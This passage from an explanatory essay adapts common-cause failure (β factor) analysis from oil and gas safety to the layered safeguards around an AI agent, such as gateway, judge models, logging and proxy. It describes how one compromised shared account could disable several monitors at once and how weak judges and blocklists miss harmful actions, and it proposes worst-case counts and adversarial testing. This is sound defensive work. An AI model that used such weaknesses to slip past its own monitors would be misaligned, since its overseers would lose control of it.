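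Field data suggest that engineers have assumed β values that are too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations with the staff who worked there. They suggest values of 11% to 20% for the main groups of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook. For gas detectors, they raised the figure from 7% to 15%. If each detector fails one time in a hundred, this increase doubles the chance that both detectors in a pair fail, from 0.00079 to 0.00157.

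The same records can also give different values of β, depending on the method. Among the level sensors, 54 had dangerous faults that automatic checks did not detect. Thirteen of these belonged to three common-cause events, which affected nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives 24%. Treating each event as a failure of only two sensors gives 13%, and a third method, which requires guessing how many sensors were in each group, gives 18%.

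### Attackers and β

None of these values should be used for failures caused by an attacker. IEC (2010) describes the checklist as a method for "hardware-related common cause failures", and a draft revision from IEC (2025) keeps β for that purpose. The data come from events such as corrosion, blocked pipes and wrong calibration, whereas an attacker can look for a component that several safeguards share.

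Suppose the company's records showed that 5% of the gateway's past failures had also affected the judge. That might be a fair estimate for next year's accidents. An intruder with account A, however, can disable the gateway, the judge and the logging system every time, but can't use that account to affect the proxy. For that intruder, the fraction is 100% for some pairs of safeguards and zero for others, so a single β for the whole stack would be wrong for every pair.

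The checklist would also give points for the wrong defences, such as separate circuit boards and tests for dust, which don't stop someone from resetting an administrator's password. Common-cause calculations also traditionally leave out cascading failures, in which one component's failure leads to another's. An intruder who moves from a laptop to an account and then to the gateway causes this kind of failure.

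Process engineers assess deliberate attacks separately from accidental failures. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added a security risk assessment, which another Kenexis podcast describes. A company with AI agents could separate the two in the same way. It could use β for accidental faults, such as a bad update to two copies of the gateway, and count the surviving safeguards when it assesses attacks.

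One distinction in the β literature does apply to an agent's safeguards. Hauge and colleagues separate the root cause of a failure, such as sand in a pipe, from the coupling factor that spreads it, such as having two similar valves on that pipe. For an agent, the root cause might be a stolen password and the coupling factor an account shared by several safeguards. The company can stop one password from controlling three safeguards even if it can't foresee every way a password could be stolen.

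### What the count leaves out

A count treats strong and weak safeguards alike. Yang tested a list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions, yet it would add as much to the count as a well-tuned gateway. Yang's full stack of five safeguards was worth only about 2.8 multiplication-equivalent layers, a rough figure because it is based on two joint misses.

It would help if the company counted only safeguards that miss at most one harmful action in ten, which matches the credit of 10 that LOPA gives a control system. This requirement is strict enough that Yang's rules and two of the judges would not have qualified.

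The company also needs to test the stack as a whole with components missing. For each row of the first table, testers can disable the listed safeguards in a test copy of the system, send harmful actions through the remaining safeguards, and record how many actions get past all of them. In the row for A, only the proxy remains, so the stack misses whatever the proxy misses. The testers should be free to look for weaknesses and adapt, as an attacker would. The company should report the result beside the count, because a lowest count of three means little if all three surviving safeguards miss the same disguised command.

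Attackers look for the weakest part that several safeguards share, which is a good reason to report the worst-case count rather than an average. But the worst-case count treats every component as equally easy to compromise. Stealing A might take one convincing email, while corrupting the model provider might take months. When two components give the same low count, the company should fix the easier target first.

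A count avoids having to guess probabilities that nobody knows, but it doesn't reflect every improvement. If the company protected A with a hardware key, the account might become much harder to steal, but the lowest count would still be one. Managers who look only at the count might reject that cheap and useful change. They should record it separately, and not raise the count because A now seems safe.

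Process engineers limit the harm from bad guesses by capping how optimistic a guess can be. IEC's 2003 edition did not let analysts assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), whatever its supplier claimed. The company could set similar limits, for example by assuming that the agent is compromised at least once a year and giving no judge model a credit above 10. These limits would be conventions rather than measurements, but they would prevent anyone from assuming that three judges each fail one time in a thousand and multiplying those rates to get a one-in-a-billion risk.

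Leaving out a component can make the count badly wrong. Once the company includes the device administrator, who controls every laptop, the lowest count is zero, whether or not the judge and the logging system have separate accounts. The company should fix this dependence on the administrator first.
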